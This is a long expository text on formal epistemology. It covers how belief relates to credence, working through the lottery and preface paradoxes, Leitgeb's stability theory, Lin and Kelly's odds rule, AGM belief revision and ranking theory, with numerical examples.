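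We should also vary the facts about Bob. If he is only 95% sure that Q is true if P is, the limit rises from 0.333 to 0.383. Unlike in Gehrlein's case, a small change in the assumption makes a small change in the result. Logical omniscience is harder to vary by degrees. We can widen a range of credences a little at a time, but there is no obvious scale for how much logic Bob has overlooked. Hooker (1994), in *Idealisation, naturalism, and rationality*, distinguishes reversible, purely quantitative idealisations from irreversible ones, and omniscience looks irreversible.

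Changing one assumption at a time can also miss cases where two assumptions interact. Transitivity seems a reasonable demand on someone with an opinion on everything, but if we allow gaps in their opinions, we have to restate it, as Jeffrey and Joyce did.

Philosophers of science disagree about how strongly agreement between models supports a result. Dethier, in *The Unity of Robustness*, argues that it can confirm a result in the same way as agreement between experiments. Lehtinen, in *Inferential rules for confirmatory robustness*, argues that deriving a result in several ways confirms it empirically only if the right kind of indirect evidence connects it with observation. For a norm, the nearest thing to observation is our considered judgement about cases, and all the models might share an assumption that conflicts with those judgements.

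The last step is to report the conclusion with its conditions. For Bob, the conclusion would be that if you are about twice as confident of P as of its negation, are certain that Q is true if P is true, and see that Q can be false only if P is false, then any credence you have that Q is false should be no more than about a third.

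## Defining belief in terms of credence

The theorem about Bob implies that any opinion he has about Q should be a credence of at least two-thirds. Whether he should also believe Q depends on what belief has to do with credence. The Lockean thesis gives the simplest answer, and Jackson, in *The relationship between belief and credence*, insists on separating two versions of it:

- Descriptive: a person believes p if and only if their credence in p is at least t.
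- Normative: a person ought to believe p if and only if they have a rational credence in p of at least t.

The threshold t lies between 1/2 and 1. On the descriptive version, nobody can have a credence above t in p without believing p. On the normative version, this is possible but irrational. Jackson points out that if the descriptive version is true, nobody could violate the normative version with the same threshold. The norm is therefore more interesting to dualists, who think belief and credence are distinct attitudes.

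### A hundred tickets and three hundred claims

Suppose t is 0.95, and a fair lottery has 100 tickets, exactly one of which will win. For each ticket, your credence that it will lose is 0.99. Henry Kyburg used a lottery like this in 1961 to show that a rational person can't always meet these three conditions:

- Threshold: they believe everything in which their credence is at least 0.95.
- Closure under conjunction: if they believe p and believe q, they believe that p and q are both true.
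- Consistency: they never believe both a proposition and its negation.

The threshold condition implies that you believe of each ticket that it will lose, and closure then implies that you believe all 100 will lose. But you are certain, and therefore believe, that one will win, so your beliefs are inconsistent. A higher threshold doesn't help, since a lottery with 1,000 tickets produces the same inconsistency for a threshold of 0.999.

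The proof uses only one half of the Lockean thesis, that a high credence is enough for belief. If belief also requires a high credence, closure fails much sooner. Your credence that the first five tickets will all lose is 0.95, but for the first six it is 0.94. So you believe of each of the six that it will lose, but you don't believe that all six will. If consistency means that all your beliefs could be true together, your beliefs about the lottery are inconsistent even without closure.

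David Makinson described the preface paradox in 1965. Suppose a historian writes a book containing 300 claims. Her credence in each is 0.99, and she treats them as independent. Her credence that they are all true is then 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.049, and her credence that at least one is false is about 0.951. If the threshold for belief is 0.95, she believes every claim in the book and also believes, as she admits in the preface, that at least one of them is false.

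Jackson uses the two cases against different halves of the Lockean thesis. It seems wrong to believe outright that your ticket will lose, so a high credence may not be enough for rational belief. The historian has researched each claim and seems right to believe it. By closure she should believe that all 300 are true, although her credence in that is only 0.049, so a high credence may not be necessary either. The preface argument is a little weaker because it depends on independence. If the claims were either all true or all false, her credence in all of them could be as high as 0.99.

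### Giving up closure

Kyburg's own response was to give up closure. A person's beliefs are then like separate good bets rather than a single account of the world. Small sets of beliefs are still guaranteed to be consistent. If some beliefs can't all be true, at least one is false in every possibility, so the credences in their negations must add up to at least 1. With a threshold of 0.95, each negation has a credence of at most 0.05, so an inconsistent set must contain at least 20 beliefs.

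Van Eijck and Renne (2014), in *Belief as Willingness to Bet*, study the logic of belief when believing something means giving it a probability above a fixed threshold. One of their examples is a race in which three horses have chances in the ratio 3:2:1. With a threshold of 1/2, you believe that horse 1 or horse 2 will win (5/6) and that horse 1 or horse 3 will win (2/3). Together, these beliefs entail that horse 1 will win, but you don't believe that, because its chance is exactly 1/2.

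This is a serious problem if beliefs are supposed to serve as premises in reasoning. Suppose Sydney is 0.95 confident that the flatmate went shopping and 0.95 confident that the flatmate buys beer on every trip. Sydney believes each claim, but the credence that both are true could be as low as 0.90, so Sydney may not believe that there is beer. Kyburg's defenders can reply that risks of error accumulate. That is a good reason to distrust a conclusion drawn from 300 premises, but a less convincing reason to distrust one drawn from two.

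Other philosophers keep closure and make exceptions to the threshold. Igor Douven proposed in 2002 that a high credence is enough for belief unless the proposition belongs to a self-undermining set. Every member of such a set is above the threshold, but none would stay above it if we supposed that all the others were true. In a lottery with 100 tickets and one winner, the propositions "ticket 1 will lose," "ticket 2 will lose," and so on form such a set, because if any 99 tickets lose, the remaining one wins.

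The exception covers almost every belief, a problem Kevin Korb had found in 1992. Suppose your credence that there is beer is 0.97. For each of the 100 tickets, consider the claim that either there is no beer or this ticket will lose. You are at least 0.99 confident of each claim. But one ticket has to win, so if all 100 claims are true, there is no beer. The belief that there is beer therefore belongs to a self-undermining set, and so does any other belief that falls short of certainty. Douven and Timothy Williamson later showed that a class of similar proposals fails in the same way.

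### Certainty in a context

If we raise the threshold for belief to 1, closure and consistency follow. When you have credence 1 in p and credence 1 in q, you have credence 0 that at least one is false, so you have credence 1 in their conjunction. At this threshold, you don't believe that your lottery ticket will lose, because your credence that it will lose is only 0.99.

One problem with defining belief as credence 1 is that people seem to be certain of very little. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports two such objections from Roorda. You may fully believe that Millard Fillmore was the thirteenth president of the United States but be more confident that he either was or wasn't a president. You would also sensibly refuse a bet that pays you a dollar if he was the thirteenth president and costs you a million if he wasn't, although someone with credence 1 should accept it.

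Clarke answers such objections in *Belief Is Credence One (In Context)* (2013) by making credence depend partly on which possibilities a person takes seriously at the time. During a quiz, you ignore the possibility that you have misremembered the list of presidents, and your credence about Fillmore is 1. Being offered the million-dollar bet makes you take that possibility seriously, and your credence drops to, say, 0.98, though your evidence is the same.

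Greco, in *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love Probability 1*, argues that this is more than a way to avoid counterexamples. Greco means a strong kind of belief that feels from the inside like knowledge, not the tentative attitude we express by saying "yes, I believe so". Limited thinkers need such beliefs to reduce the possibilities to a manageable number. They then divide their credence among the possibilities that remain, as when someone deciding whether to take an umbrella gives 0.4 to rain and 0.6 to a dry day. Anything true in all the remaining possibilities automatically has credence 1. Greco adds that the view explains why you can say "my ticket will very probably lose" but not "my ticket will lose". You should assert only what you know, knowing requires strong belief, and strong belief requires credence 1.

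This view handles the lottery well. You can ignore the possibility that ticket 1 wins, but you can't ignore all 100 possibilities, because none would be left. It has to treat the historian as changing contexts, so that she takes her early claims for granted while writing later chapters but stops doing so when she writes the preface. This may be how authors think, but it means that she never believes every claim and also believes that there is a mistake at the same time, even though she seems to be sincerely reporting both.

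*Belief, Certainty and Vagueness* considers Clarke's appeal to context and rejects it. Clarke's view also makes credences harder to measure. In Ramsey's method, Sydney compares gambles, but if considering a gamble changes which possibilities Sydney takes seriously, the comparison may reveal a credence that Sydney didn't have a moment earlier. In an exchange with Clarke, Staffel distinguishes a mental state from a model of it, which suggests a more modest reading. A credence of 1 would then mean that the model leaves out the possibility of error, which doesn't imply that the person is maximally confident.

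Moss also connects belief with certainty, but treats belief talk as loose talk of certainty. People say it is three o'clock when it is two minutes past, and nobody objects unless the two minutes matter. On this view, believing something means being close enough to certain of it for present purposes. The historian is close enough to certain of each claim but not of all 300 together, because small doubts add up, just as 300 two-minute delays add up to ten hours. Closure can fail for this looser kind of certainty, but it holds for strict certainty, which may be why it seems so plausible.

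### Confidence without belief

Williamson (2020), in *Knowledge, Credence, and the Strength of Belief*, denies that any credence amounts to outright belief. In his example, Lottie has one of 10,000 tickets in a fair lottery. She bets in line with its 0.9999 chance of losing, but is careful not to form a belief about whether it will lose. The ticket wins. Williamson argues that Lottie wasn't mistaken about anything. She would have been mistaken if she had believed that her ticket would lose, so she didn't believe it.

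A defender of the descriptive Lockean thesis can reply that Lottie did have a false belief, though a very reasonable one, and that nobody can withhold belief as she supposedly did. The example makes this reply look strained but doesn't refute it. On the normative version, someone could be like Lottie but would be irrational, whereas Williamson thinks she is merely cautious.

In Williamson's other example, Indira knows that someone will toss a fair coin infinitely many times. The chance of n heads in a row is 1/2ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the chance of getting tails at least once is 1. Indira's credence that tails will come up matches that chance, but she keeps an open mind about whether it will, and every toss lands heads. So even credence 1 isn't enough for belief. Greco can accept this, because the argument about remaining possibilities shows only that belief guarantees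 credence 1. Indira hasn't excluded the all-heads sequence, even though her credence in it is 0. But then belief depends on which possibilities a person has excluded, and the credence function alone doesn't determine that.

For Williamson, to believe p outright is to be disposed to rely on p as a premise in deciding what to do. Lottie relies on the premise that her chance of losing is 0.9999, which has different consequences from the premise that she will lose.

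Lara Buchak separates belief from credence because she thinks they respond differently to evidence. Suppose a bus hit your parked car during the night. In one version, all you know is that the blue company runs 90% of the buses in the area. In the other, the blue and red companies run equal numbers, and an eyewitness who is 90% reliable says that the bus was blue. Your credence that it was blue is 0.9 in both versions. Buchak thinks that only the eyewitness could justify an outright belief, and her view has some support from legal practice, since courts don't convict people on statistics alone. If she is right, no credence threshold for belief can be correct, even one that varies with context, because the same credence in the same proposition would justify belief in one version and not in the other. Some Lockeans reply that statistics can justify belief too, but they have to explain the courts'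 reluctance another way.

### Leitgeb's stability theory

In *The Stability Theory of Belief*, Leitgeb (2014) keeps closure and consistency while still allowing beliefs with a credence below 1, by letting the threshold depend on the person's credences. He finds in Hume the idea that a rational belief is a high credence that would stay high if the person learned anything compatible with what they believe.

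Let B be the set of possibilities that fit everything a person believes. With a cut-off of one half, B is *stable* if c(B | E) is greater than 1/2 for every proposition E that includes at least one member of B. The hardest test is an E that contains a single member of B, call it w, and everything outside B. In that case

c(B | E) = c(w) / (c(w) + c(outside B)),

which is greater than 1/2 only if c(w) is greater than c(outside B). So B is stable exactly when each of its members is more probable than everything outside it combined.

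Suppose Sydney has lost some keys and has a credence of 0.55 that they are in the coat, 0.28 that they are in the desk, 0.10 that they are in the car, and 0.07 that they are in the office.

| Where the keys might be | Least likely member | Everything outside | Stable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coat | 0.55 | 0.45 | Yes |
| Coat or desk | 0.28 | 0.17 | Yes |
| Coat, desk or car | 0.10 | 0.07 | Yes |
| Any of the four | 0.07 | 0 | Yes |
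| Coat or car | 0.10 | 0.35 | No |
| Coat, desk or office | 0.07 | 0.10 | No |

The theory allows Sydney to adopt any stable set as a strongest belief and to believe whatever follows from it. A bold Sydney believes that the keys are in the coat, and a more cautious one believes only that they are in the coat or on the desk. The cautious Sydney's beliefs are exactly the propositions with a credence of at least 0.83, which is the credence in "coat or desk". A threshold of 0.90 would violate closure, because Sydney would believe that the keys aren't at the office (0.93) and that they aren't in the car (0.90), but not that they are in neither place (0.83).

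Leitgeb proved that a person's strongest belief is stable exactly when their beliefs are consistent, closed under logical consequence, and in line with a threshold equal to their credence in that strongest belief. At a cut-off of one half, the test for stability needs only comparisons of confidence, so it could apply to someone who has no numerical credences. In *Probabilistically stable revision and comparative probability*, Mierzewski (2025) studies how beliefs chosen by the stability rule change as evidence arrives.

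In the 100-ticket lottery, each possibility has a credence of 0.01. If you leave out even one ticket, each remaining ticket is no more probable than what you left out, so only the whole set is stable. You can believe that some ticket will win, but nothing more specific. This avoids the paradox and fits the judgement that you shouldn't believe your ticket will lose.

The theory is less successful with other lotteries. Greco endorses Staffel's argument that it has trouble when there may be no winner or when some tickets have better chances than others. Suppose each of 100 tickets has a 0.004 chance of winning, and there is a 0.6 chance that nobody wins. Since 0.6 is greater than 0.4, the chance that some ticket wins, "nobody wins" is stable, and on this theory you may believe that every ticket will lose. If it is wrong to believe that your ticket will lose in an ordinary lottery, it is hard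 to see why it should be all right here.

In other cases the theory seems to allow too little belief. Hanti Lin and Kevin Kelly imagine a doctor whose credence that a patient will survive exactly n months is 1/2ⁿ. The doctor is more than 99.9% confident that the patient will die within a year. But the credence in any month equals the credence in all later months combined, so again only the whole set is stable, and the doctor can't believe anything informative about how long the patient has left. If we move a tiny amount of credence from the third month to the first, the doctor may then believe that the patient will be dead within two months. Eric Raidl and Niels Skovgaard-Olsen think stability is too strict a condition on belief and is better suited to an analysis of knowledge.

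Lin and Kelly propose ruling out an answer when some other answer is more than a fixed number of times as probable. If that number is 10, the doctor rules out survival for five months or more, because the first month is at least 16 times as probable as any of those later months. The rule also preserves closure and consistency. But following it can mean believing something very improbable. Suppose your neighbour holds 50 of the 1,000 tickets in a lottery, and 950 other people hold one each. Your neighbour is 50 times as likely to win as anyone else, so if the question is who will win, the rule implies that you should believe your neighbour will, even though your credence in that is only 0.05.

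### Does belief depend on the question?

Leitgeb's result for the 100-ticket lottery treats each ticket's win as a separate possibility. If you ask only whether ticket 1 will win, there are two possibilities, with credences of 0.01 and 0.99. Since 0.99 is greater than 0.01, "ticket 1 will lose" is stable, and you may believe it. You may do so without having learned anything about the lottery, simply because you stopped distinguishing between the other 99 tickets.

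We can also ask about several tickets individually and group the rest together. If we ask about 49, your credence that the winning ticket is in the group is 0.51, which is greater than 0.49, so you may believe that all 49 will lose. If we ask about 50, you may not believe that all of them will lose. A cut-off of 0.95 instead of one half would reduce the limit from 49 tickets to four.

Some recent work treats this sort of dependence as a fact about belief. Jovićević (2025), in *A semantics for weak, question-sensitive belief*, gives the example of a marble drawn at random from an urn with 45 blue marbles, 30 green, 15 red and 10 yellow. If the question is what colour it is, it seems fine to believe that it is blue. If the question is whether it is blue or not, it seems better to believe that it isn't. Belief on this view resembles a best guess. A person believes the most specific answer that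 is more than t times as probable as its equally specific rivals, where a higher t means more caution. With t at 1, the answer is "blue". With t at 1.6 it is "blue or green", because blue is only 1.5 times as probable as green, while "blue or green" (0.75) is about 1.67 times as probable as its closest rival, "green or red" (0.45). (The rule doesn't count "blue or red" as a rival, because it skips green.)

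Leitgeb's theory can't produce this reversal. A stable set always has a credence above one half, so you can't believe on one question that the marble is blue and on another that it isn't. But closure holds only among answers to a single question, so beliefs on different questions can still conflict as a group. If you ask about each of the 100 tickets in turn, you may believe of each that it will lose, and these beliefs can't all be true.

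Whether this is a defect depends partly on what beliefs are. If a belief is something stored in the mind, as Fodor thought, it would be strange for it to disappear because someone mentioned ticket 2. If beliefs serve to settle questions, we should expect them to vary with the question. There is also some independent evidence that questions affect people's opinions. Jovićević borrows an example from Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo, in which someone who can't think of an English word ending in "-mt" may be certain, when asked, that "dreamt" is one. But that example concerns recall, and gives no reason to think that grouping lottery tickets together should affect what people believe.

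Guesses and answers given in conversation seem to be question-sensitive. The case for extending this to all belief is weaker, because people hold most of their beliefs while they aren't considering any question. Sydney believes "I have a head" without asking what might be there instead. A theory that makes such beliefs depend on a question has to specify which question, and Leitgeb's formula doesn't do this because it applies only after someone has chosen the possibilities.

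Kyburg's proof shows that nobody can combine a fixed threshold below 1 with closure and consistency in every lottery, and Leitgeb's theorem shows what we can keep if the threshold may vary. Choosing between them requires deciding whether people believe that their tickets will lose, and philosophers disagree about that. John Hawthorne, Daniel Rothschild and Levi Spectre argue that "believe" and "think" ordinarily refer to a weak attitude, and that the strong belief that interests philosophers is a theoretical invention. *Strong belief is ordinary* replies that this conclusion needs the further premise that ordinary speech has no other way of referring to a strong attitude. "I think my ticket will lose" sounds fine but "my ticket will lose" doesn't, so the judgements about lotteries may concern two attitudes instead of one. We can't infer which of them the historian has towards her 300 claims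 from her credence of 0.049 that they are all true, so we would have to look at whether she states the claims without qualification and builds further arguments on them.

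## Testing the definition when evidence arrives

A definition of belief in terms of credence should also give sensible results when people learn things. When you learn E, you can revise your old beliefs directly, by a rule that doesn't mention credences, or you can conditionalize your credences on E and apply the definition to the result. In *Propositional Reasoning that Tracks Probabilistic Reasoning*, Lin and Kelly (2012) say that a definition *tracks* conditionalization if both methods always lead to the same beliefs. They want this because beliefs are useful as premises only if people can reason from them without constantly consulting the credences behind them.

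### Preservation and the late bus

Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published the standard theory of belief revision in 1985, and philosophers call it AGM after their initials. It assumes that a person's beliefs are consistent and closed under logical consequence, and its guiding idea is to change them as little as possible. Two of its postulates matter most here:

- Preservation: if E is consistent with everything you believe, learning E should not make you drop a belief.
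- Inclusion: after learning E, you should believe only what follows from E together with your old beliefs.

If E is consistent with your beliefs, you only add it and draw the logical consequences. If E contradicts your beliefs, you have to give some of them up, and in AGM the choice depends on how *entrenched* each one is compared with the others.

The Lockean thesis, that belief is credence at or above a threshold, conflicts with Preservation. Suppose the threshold is 0.85 and Sydney is taking a bus to the station. If the bus is on time, Sydney is certain to catch the train. If the bus is late, Sydney will probably still catch the train.

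| Possibility | Credence before | Credence after learning that the bus is late |
|---|---|---|
| Bus late, Sydney catches the train | 0.46 | 0.79 |
| Bus on time, Sydney catches the train | 0.42 | 0 |
| Bus late, Sydney misses the train | 0.12 | 0.21 |

Sydney's credence in catching the train is 0.88, so Sydney believes it. No more specific proposition reaches 0.85, so Sydney's beliefs are consistent and closed, and this isn't another version of the lottery paradox. Sydney's credence that the bus is on time is only 0.42, so Sydney doesn't believe that. Then Sydney learns that the bus is late. This contradicts nothing Sydney believed, but the credence in catching the train falls to 0.46/0.58, or about 0.79, and Sydney stops believing it.

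### Changing the threshold

Raising the threshold helps only if we raise it to 1. With a threshold of 0.99, credences of 0.500, 0.491 and 0.009 in the three rows produce the same result, because the credence in catching the train falls from 0.991 to about 0.982. Gärdenfors proved in 1986 that beliefs with a threshold of 1 satisfy AGM. But conditionalization never lowers a credence of 1, so evidence could then never make anyone give up a belief. Clarke and Greco, who identify belief with credence 1 in a context, have to explain lost beliefs by changes of context.

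*Two Approaches to Belief Revision* (Shear and Fitelson 2018) showed that low thresholds do better. Thresholds above 1/2 and up to about 0.618, the inverse of the golden ratio, satisfy the basic AGM postulates, provided the person's beliefs are consistent and closed both before and after learning. With a threshold of 0.6, for instance, Sydney would keep believing in the train.

Without that proviso, low thresholds have a worse problem, because learning something you already believed can switch you from believing X to believing its negation. Suppose you believe both X and E, so your credence in each is at least the threshold t, and you then learn E. Your credence in "E and not X" was at most 1 − t, so your new credence in not-X is at most (1 − t)/t. If t is 0.6, that can be as high as 0.67, which is above the threshold. The switch is impossible if (1 − t)/t is less than t, which holds exactly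 when t is above 0.618. A threshold of 0.85 therefore rules it out, but Sydney still loses the belief about the train.

We might instead attribute the problem to conditionalization, which makes the evidence certain. *On Lockean beliefs that are deductively closed and minimal change* (2025) studies a rule that raises the credence in the evidence only to the threshold. If Sydney's credence that the bus is late rises from 0.58 to 0.85 and the ratios within each case stay the same, the credence in catching the train falls to about 0.82, so Sydney still loses the belief.

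### Doubts about Preservation

Sydney's change of mind seems sensible. Part of the reason for expecting to catch the train was the chance that the bus would be on time, and that chance is gone. John Pollock complained that theories like AGM don't represent a person's reasons. AGM treats beliefs as a set and doesn't record which beliefs support which, so it has no way to drop a belief when that belief loses its support.

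Robert Stalnaker found a counterexample that involves no probabilities. Sophia believes that Verdi is Italian and that Bizet and Satie are French. She learns that Verdi and Bizet are compatriots, and concludes that they are both Italian or both French. She still believes that Satie is French. Then she learns that Bizet and Satie are compatriots. This is consistent with what she now believes, so if Preservation holds, she should conclude that all three are French. But it seems just as reasonable for her to think that they might all be Italian.

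According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defenders of Preservation reply that such stories leave out part of what the person believed or learned. They could say that Sydney thought catching the train was likely but never believed outright that it would happen. This reply is somewhat plausible, since Sydney thought all along that the bus was probably late and would have dropped the belief once that was confirmed. But it depends on the view that an attitude this easy to dislodge isn't a belief.

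### Lin and Kelly's impossibility theorem

Lin and Kelly proved that the conflict isn't peculiar to thresholds. Their theorem concerns any rule that determines a person's beliefs about some question from their credences in its possible answers. The following conditions can't all hold:

- The question has at least three possible answers, and the person's beliefs about it are always consistent and closed under logic.
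- The two routes always agree.
- For each answer, there is a range of credences short of certainty at which the person believes it.
- There is also a range of credences at which the person believes only that one of several answers is correct.
- If the person believes an answer, they would still believe it if they became more confident of it and the ratios among the other answers stayed the same.
- Revision satisfies both Preservation and Inclusion.

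A simple case shows how the conflict arises. Suppose your credences in A, B and C are 0.45, 0.41 and 0.14. Suppose that when two answers are left, you believe the more likely one only if it is more than three times as probable as the other.

If you learned that B is false, you would believe A, because A is about 3.2 times as probable as C (0.45/0.14). By Inclusion, you must already believe "A or B". If you learned that A is false, you wouldn't believe B, because B is only about 2.9 times as probable as C (0.41/0.14). But if the strongest thing you now believe were B or "A or B", Preservation would make you keep that belief on learning that A is false, and you would then believe B. So you must already believe A outright, with a credence of 0.45. Now suppose you learn that C is false. By Preservation, you still believe A, even though it is only 1.1 times as probable as B and you were supposed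 to believe it only if it was more than three times as probable.

Lin and Kelly's general proof shows that, even with different standards for different pairs of answers, you could suspend judgement between two remaining answers only at a single exact ratio of credences. That would make you far too opinionated, so anyone who accepts the other conditions has to give up Preservation or Inclusion.

### An odds rule that passes the test

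Lin and Kelly give up Preservation. Their rule excludes an answer when some other answer is more than a fixed number of times as probable. Its advantage appears only when people learn something. Conditionalization preserves the probability ratios between the answers that the new evidence doesn't rule out, so it also preserves the comparisons that the rule uses.

Suppose at most one of two colleagues, Alice and Bob, owns a Ford. Your credence is 0.6 that Alice does, 0.3 that Bob does and 0.1 that nobody does, and you exclude an answer when another is more than four times as probable. "Alice" is six times as probable as "nobody", so you exclude "nobody" and believe that one of them owns a Ford. No other ratio is above four, so the only difference in plausibility you recognize is that "Alice" ranks above "nobody".

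Now you learn that Alice was driving a rented car and doesn't own a car. On the direct route, you cross Alice off. Your ranking doesn't place Bob above "nobody", so you leave both answers open. On the other route, your credences become 0.75 for Bob and 0.25 for "nobody". That ratio of three is too small to rule out "nobody", so you again leave both open. On both routes, you drop the belief that Alice or Bob owns a Ford, even though the evidence was consistent with it. With three answers there are only nineteen possible rankings of this kind, so a person could revise their beliefs by remembering a ranking instead of exact credences.

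The rule keeps a weaker logic of revision, in which Inclusion still holds. If you would believe X after learning E and also after learning that E is false, you already believe X. Learning a consequence of your beliefs never makes you drop one of them. A threshold can violate this last principle if we also require people to believe the consequences of what they believe. Suppose the threshold is 3/4 and three lottery tickets have chances of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 of winning. You believe that tickets 2 and 3 will lose, and infer that ticket 1 will win. Then you learn that someone has withdrawn ticket 3. Ticket 1's chance of winning rises to 2/3, which is still below the threshold, and ticket 2's chance of losing falls to 2/3. You no longer believe that ticket 2 will lose, so you can't infer that ticket 1 will win, and you stop believing it even though it has become more likely.

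Lin and Kelly also connect Preservation with Gettier's problem. If Bob does own a Ford, your original belief that one of them owns a Ford was true and justified, but it wasn't knowledge, because it depended on the false idea that Alice owned one. Lin and Kelly think that a theory of rational belief should represent this dependence by having you drop the belief when you learn that Alice doesn't own a Ford, which Preservation forbids. A defender of AGM could answer that the dependence matters to knowledge and not to belief, but would then need another way to represent it.

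The agreement between the routes has a limit, because Lin and Kelly assume that evidence only rules out answers to the question. In *Belief Revision from Probability*, Goodman and Salow (2023) describe a deck that is either normal or one of 52 trick decks, one for each card, containing 52 copies of that card. Your credence that the deck is normal is 0.20, and you divide the other 0.80 equally among the trick decks. If you exclude an answer when another is more than three times as probable, you believe that the deck is normal, because that is 13 times as probable as any one trick deck. But whichever card you draw, the matching trick deck becomes four times as probable as the normal deck, so you then believe that you have the trick deck. You can know in advance that you will reverse your belief.

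### Deriving revision from probability

*Belief Revision* contrasts AGM, which starts from abstract principles of revision, with deriving the principles from a more concrete theory, as Goodman and Salow do. On their definition, you go through the answers to a question from most to least probable, including tied answers together, until the total probability of the included answers reaches a threshold t. You then believe that one of the included answers is correct, along with everything that follows from this and your evidence. High credence is therefore necessary for belief but not sufficient. If t is above 1/2, you can't foresee a reversal like the one with the cards. If your credence in a trick deck would be above 1/2 after every possible draw, it is above 1/2 now, because your present credence is an average of the later ones. So you can't now believe that the deck is normal.

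For Sydney, with t at 0.85, the definition agrees with the simple threshold. Goodman and Salow argue that beliefs should behave this way, using the example of a fair coin that is flipped until it lands heads. With t at 0.99, you believe that the coin will land heads within seven flips, because the chance is 127/128. If the first flip lands tails, you believe that the coin will land heads within the next seven, and you no longer rule out the first heads coming on the eighth flip. Tails on the first flip was consistent with everything you believed, so Preservation fails. This seems right, because otherwise you would become more and more certain that the coin was due to land heads.

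Inclusion fails too. Suppose you leave before the first flip, and someone tells you later that heads came up within seven flips. You already believed this, but now you are certain of it. The chance that it took at most six is now 126/127, which is above 0.99, so you come to believe that as well, although it doesn't follow logically from anything you believed. Goodman and Salow think this should be unsurprising, because confirming a belief gives you more evidence to draw conclusions from. Learning something you already believe still never makes you drop a belief.

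It also never makes you reverse a belief, but other evidence can. Suppose you are 90% confident that a deck is normal and 10% confident that it consists of 52 aces of spades. You believe it is normal. You then draw an ace of spades, which could also happen with a normal deck, and your credence in the trick deck rises to just over 0.85. If the question is only whether the deck is normal, you now believe that it isn't.

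Goodman and Salow proved that such reversals can't happen if evidence changes the relative probability of two answers only when it rules one of them out. We can often meet this condition by asking a more detailed question, but sometimes we then lose reasonable beliefs. Before 100 flips of a fair coin, you can reasonably believe that there won't be more than 90 heads. Seeing tails on the first flip makes 49 heads more likely relative to 51, but rules out neither. To avoid such shifts, you would have to ask for the exact sequence of heads and tails. Every sequence is equally likely, so you would have no beliefs about the result.

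### Keeping Preservation

According to Leitgeb's stability theory, what happens to Sydney is due to the fixed threshold. With a cut-off of one half, "Sydney catches the train" is stable because even the less likely of the two possibilities it covers, at 0.42, is more probable than missing the train, at 0.12. When Sydney learns that the bus is late, the remaining possibility is still more probable than missing the train, so Sydney can keep the belief. The threshold, which equals the credence in Sydney's strongest belief, falls from 0.88 to 0.79.

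The same reasoning shows that any stable set remains stable when you remove possibilities that the evidence rules out, as long as some member survives. So a person with stable beliefs can always satisfy Preservation. Leitgeb also proved that if your revisions always satisfy AGM, and you never believe anything with a credence of r or less, your beliefs must be stable with a cut-off of r. Anyone who wants to meet both conditions must therefore accept stability's unwelcome results, such as the doctor being unable to believe that a patient will die within a year.

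Lin and Kelly's theorem doesn't apply to Leitgeb's theory because the theory usually allows several stable sets, so credences don't determine beliefs. Mierzewski studies a stricter version on which people must adopt the smallest stable set. The two routes then agree by definition, but Inclusion fails. Suppose Sydney learns only that Sydney will catch the train. The credence that the bus is late becomes 0.46/0.88, or about 0.52, which makes "the bus is late" stable on its own. So Sydney must come to believe that the bus is late because of the news about the train. A higher cut-off would prevent this failure, but by the theorem it couldn't prevent every one.

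Mierzewski also found a complete description of this kind of revision that doesn't mention numbers. The description requires a condition like Scott's on comparisons of confidence, and no ranking of possibilities by plausibility can represent this kind of revision. So someone could state the rule without mentioning probability, but following it would still require keeping track of much of the information in the probabilities.

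Wolfgang Spohn's ranking theory, which he introduced in 1988, gives outright belief its own dynamics. A *ranking function* assigns each possibility a whole number, or infinity, for how firmly the person disbelieves it, and at least one possibility gets 0. The rank of a proposition is the lowest rank among its possibilities, and the person believes A if the rank of not-A is above 0. To learn E, they discard the possibilities in which E is false and subtract E's old rank from those that remain:

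rank(A | E) = rank(A and E) − rank(E).

Suppose Sydney gives rank 2 to missing the train and 0 to the other two possibilities. Sydney then believes they will catch the train, and still does after learning that the bus is late, because missing the train keeps its rank of 2. If Sydney next learns that the train has gone, subtracting 2 lowers the rank of missing it to 0, and Sydney believes they have missed it. Ranking theory returns a complete ranking function after each revision, whereas AGM turns a set of beliefs and an ordering of entrenchment into a new set of beliefs without a new ordering for the next revision.

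Ranking functions keep beliefs consistent and closed, and they satisfy both Preservation and Inclusion, partly because small doubts don't add up. If the historian gives rank 2 to the falsity of each of her 300 claims, the proposition that at least one is false also has rank 2. She therefore believes that all 300 are true just as firmly as she believes any one of them. This fits the idea of treating each claim as settled, but it makes her preface hard to understand. Ranks also lack an agreed theory of decision, so a person who used them might still need credences to choose between bets.

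Preservation also depends on counting even the weakest disbelief in a claim's negation as enough for believing the claim. Suppose Sydney's ranks are 0 for catching the train with the bus on time, 1 for catching it with the bus late and 2 for missing it, and that believing something requires its negation to have a rank above 1. Sydney then believes the train will be caught but has no belief about whether the bus is late. Learning that it is late subtracts 1 from the ranks of the remaining possibilities, so missing the train drops to rank 1 and Sydney loses the belief. The conflict with Preservation can therefore arise without probabilities, wherever belief requires more than the least degree of firmness.

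### Premises a critic can refuse

The table assumes that evidence only rules out possibilities already in the model.

| Account | Closed under logic | Preservation | Inclusion | Belief requires high credence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold below 1 | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Lin and Kelly | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Goodman and Salow | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Smallest stable set | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, above the cut-off |
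| Ranking functions, any positive rank | Yes | Yes | Yes | No link to credence |

If a person can sometimes suspend judgement and can believe things without being certain, Lin and Kelly's theorem rules out a theory in which credences settle the person's beliefs and AGM governs how those beliefs change. The theorem doesn't refute Kyburg, who rejects closure, or show which of its conditions is false.

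There are good reasons to question Inclusion. Suppose that seeing a hundred black ravens convinces someone that all ravens are black. Inclusion implies that they already believed that either all ravens are black or one of the first hundred they saw would not be. But few people have an opinion in advance about where the first exception would turn up. Defenders of the Lockean thesis can't use this objection, because the credence in "if E, then X", understood as "not-E or X", is always at least as high as the credence in X given E. If the credence in X given E reaches the threshold for belief, then the credence in "if E, then X" had reached it before the person learned E. To reject Inclusion, one has to deny that high credence is enough for belief, as Goodman and Salow do.

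A critic can also deny that credences determine beliefs. Buchak does, because she thinks an eyewitness to the bus accident can justify a belief that statistics can't. On Leitgeb's more permissive theory, credences don't determine beliefs because two people who now have the same credences may have arrived at them from different beliefs, and each may keep a different stable set. The critic then has to explain what else determines belief, whether the kind of evidence or the person's earlier opinions, and how new evidence changes the belief and the credence together. If you discover that the eyewitness was asleep, you should lose both your belief that the bus was blue and most of your confidence in it.

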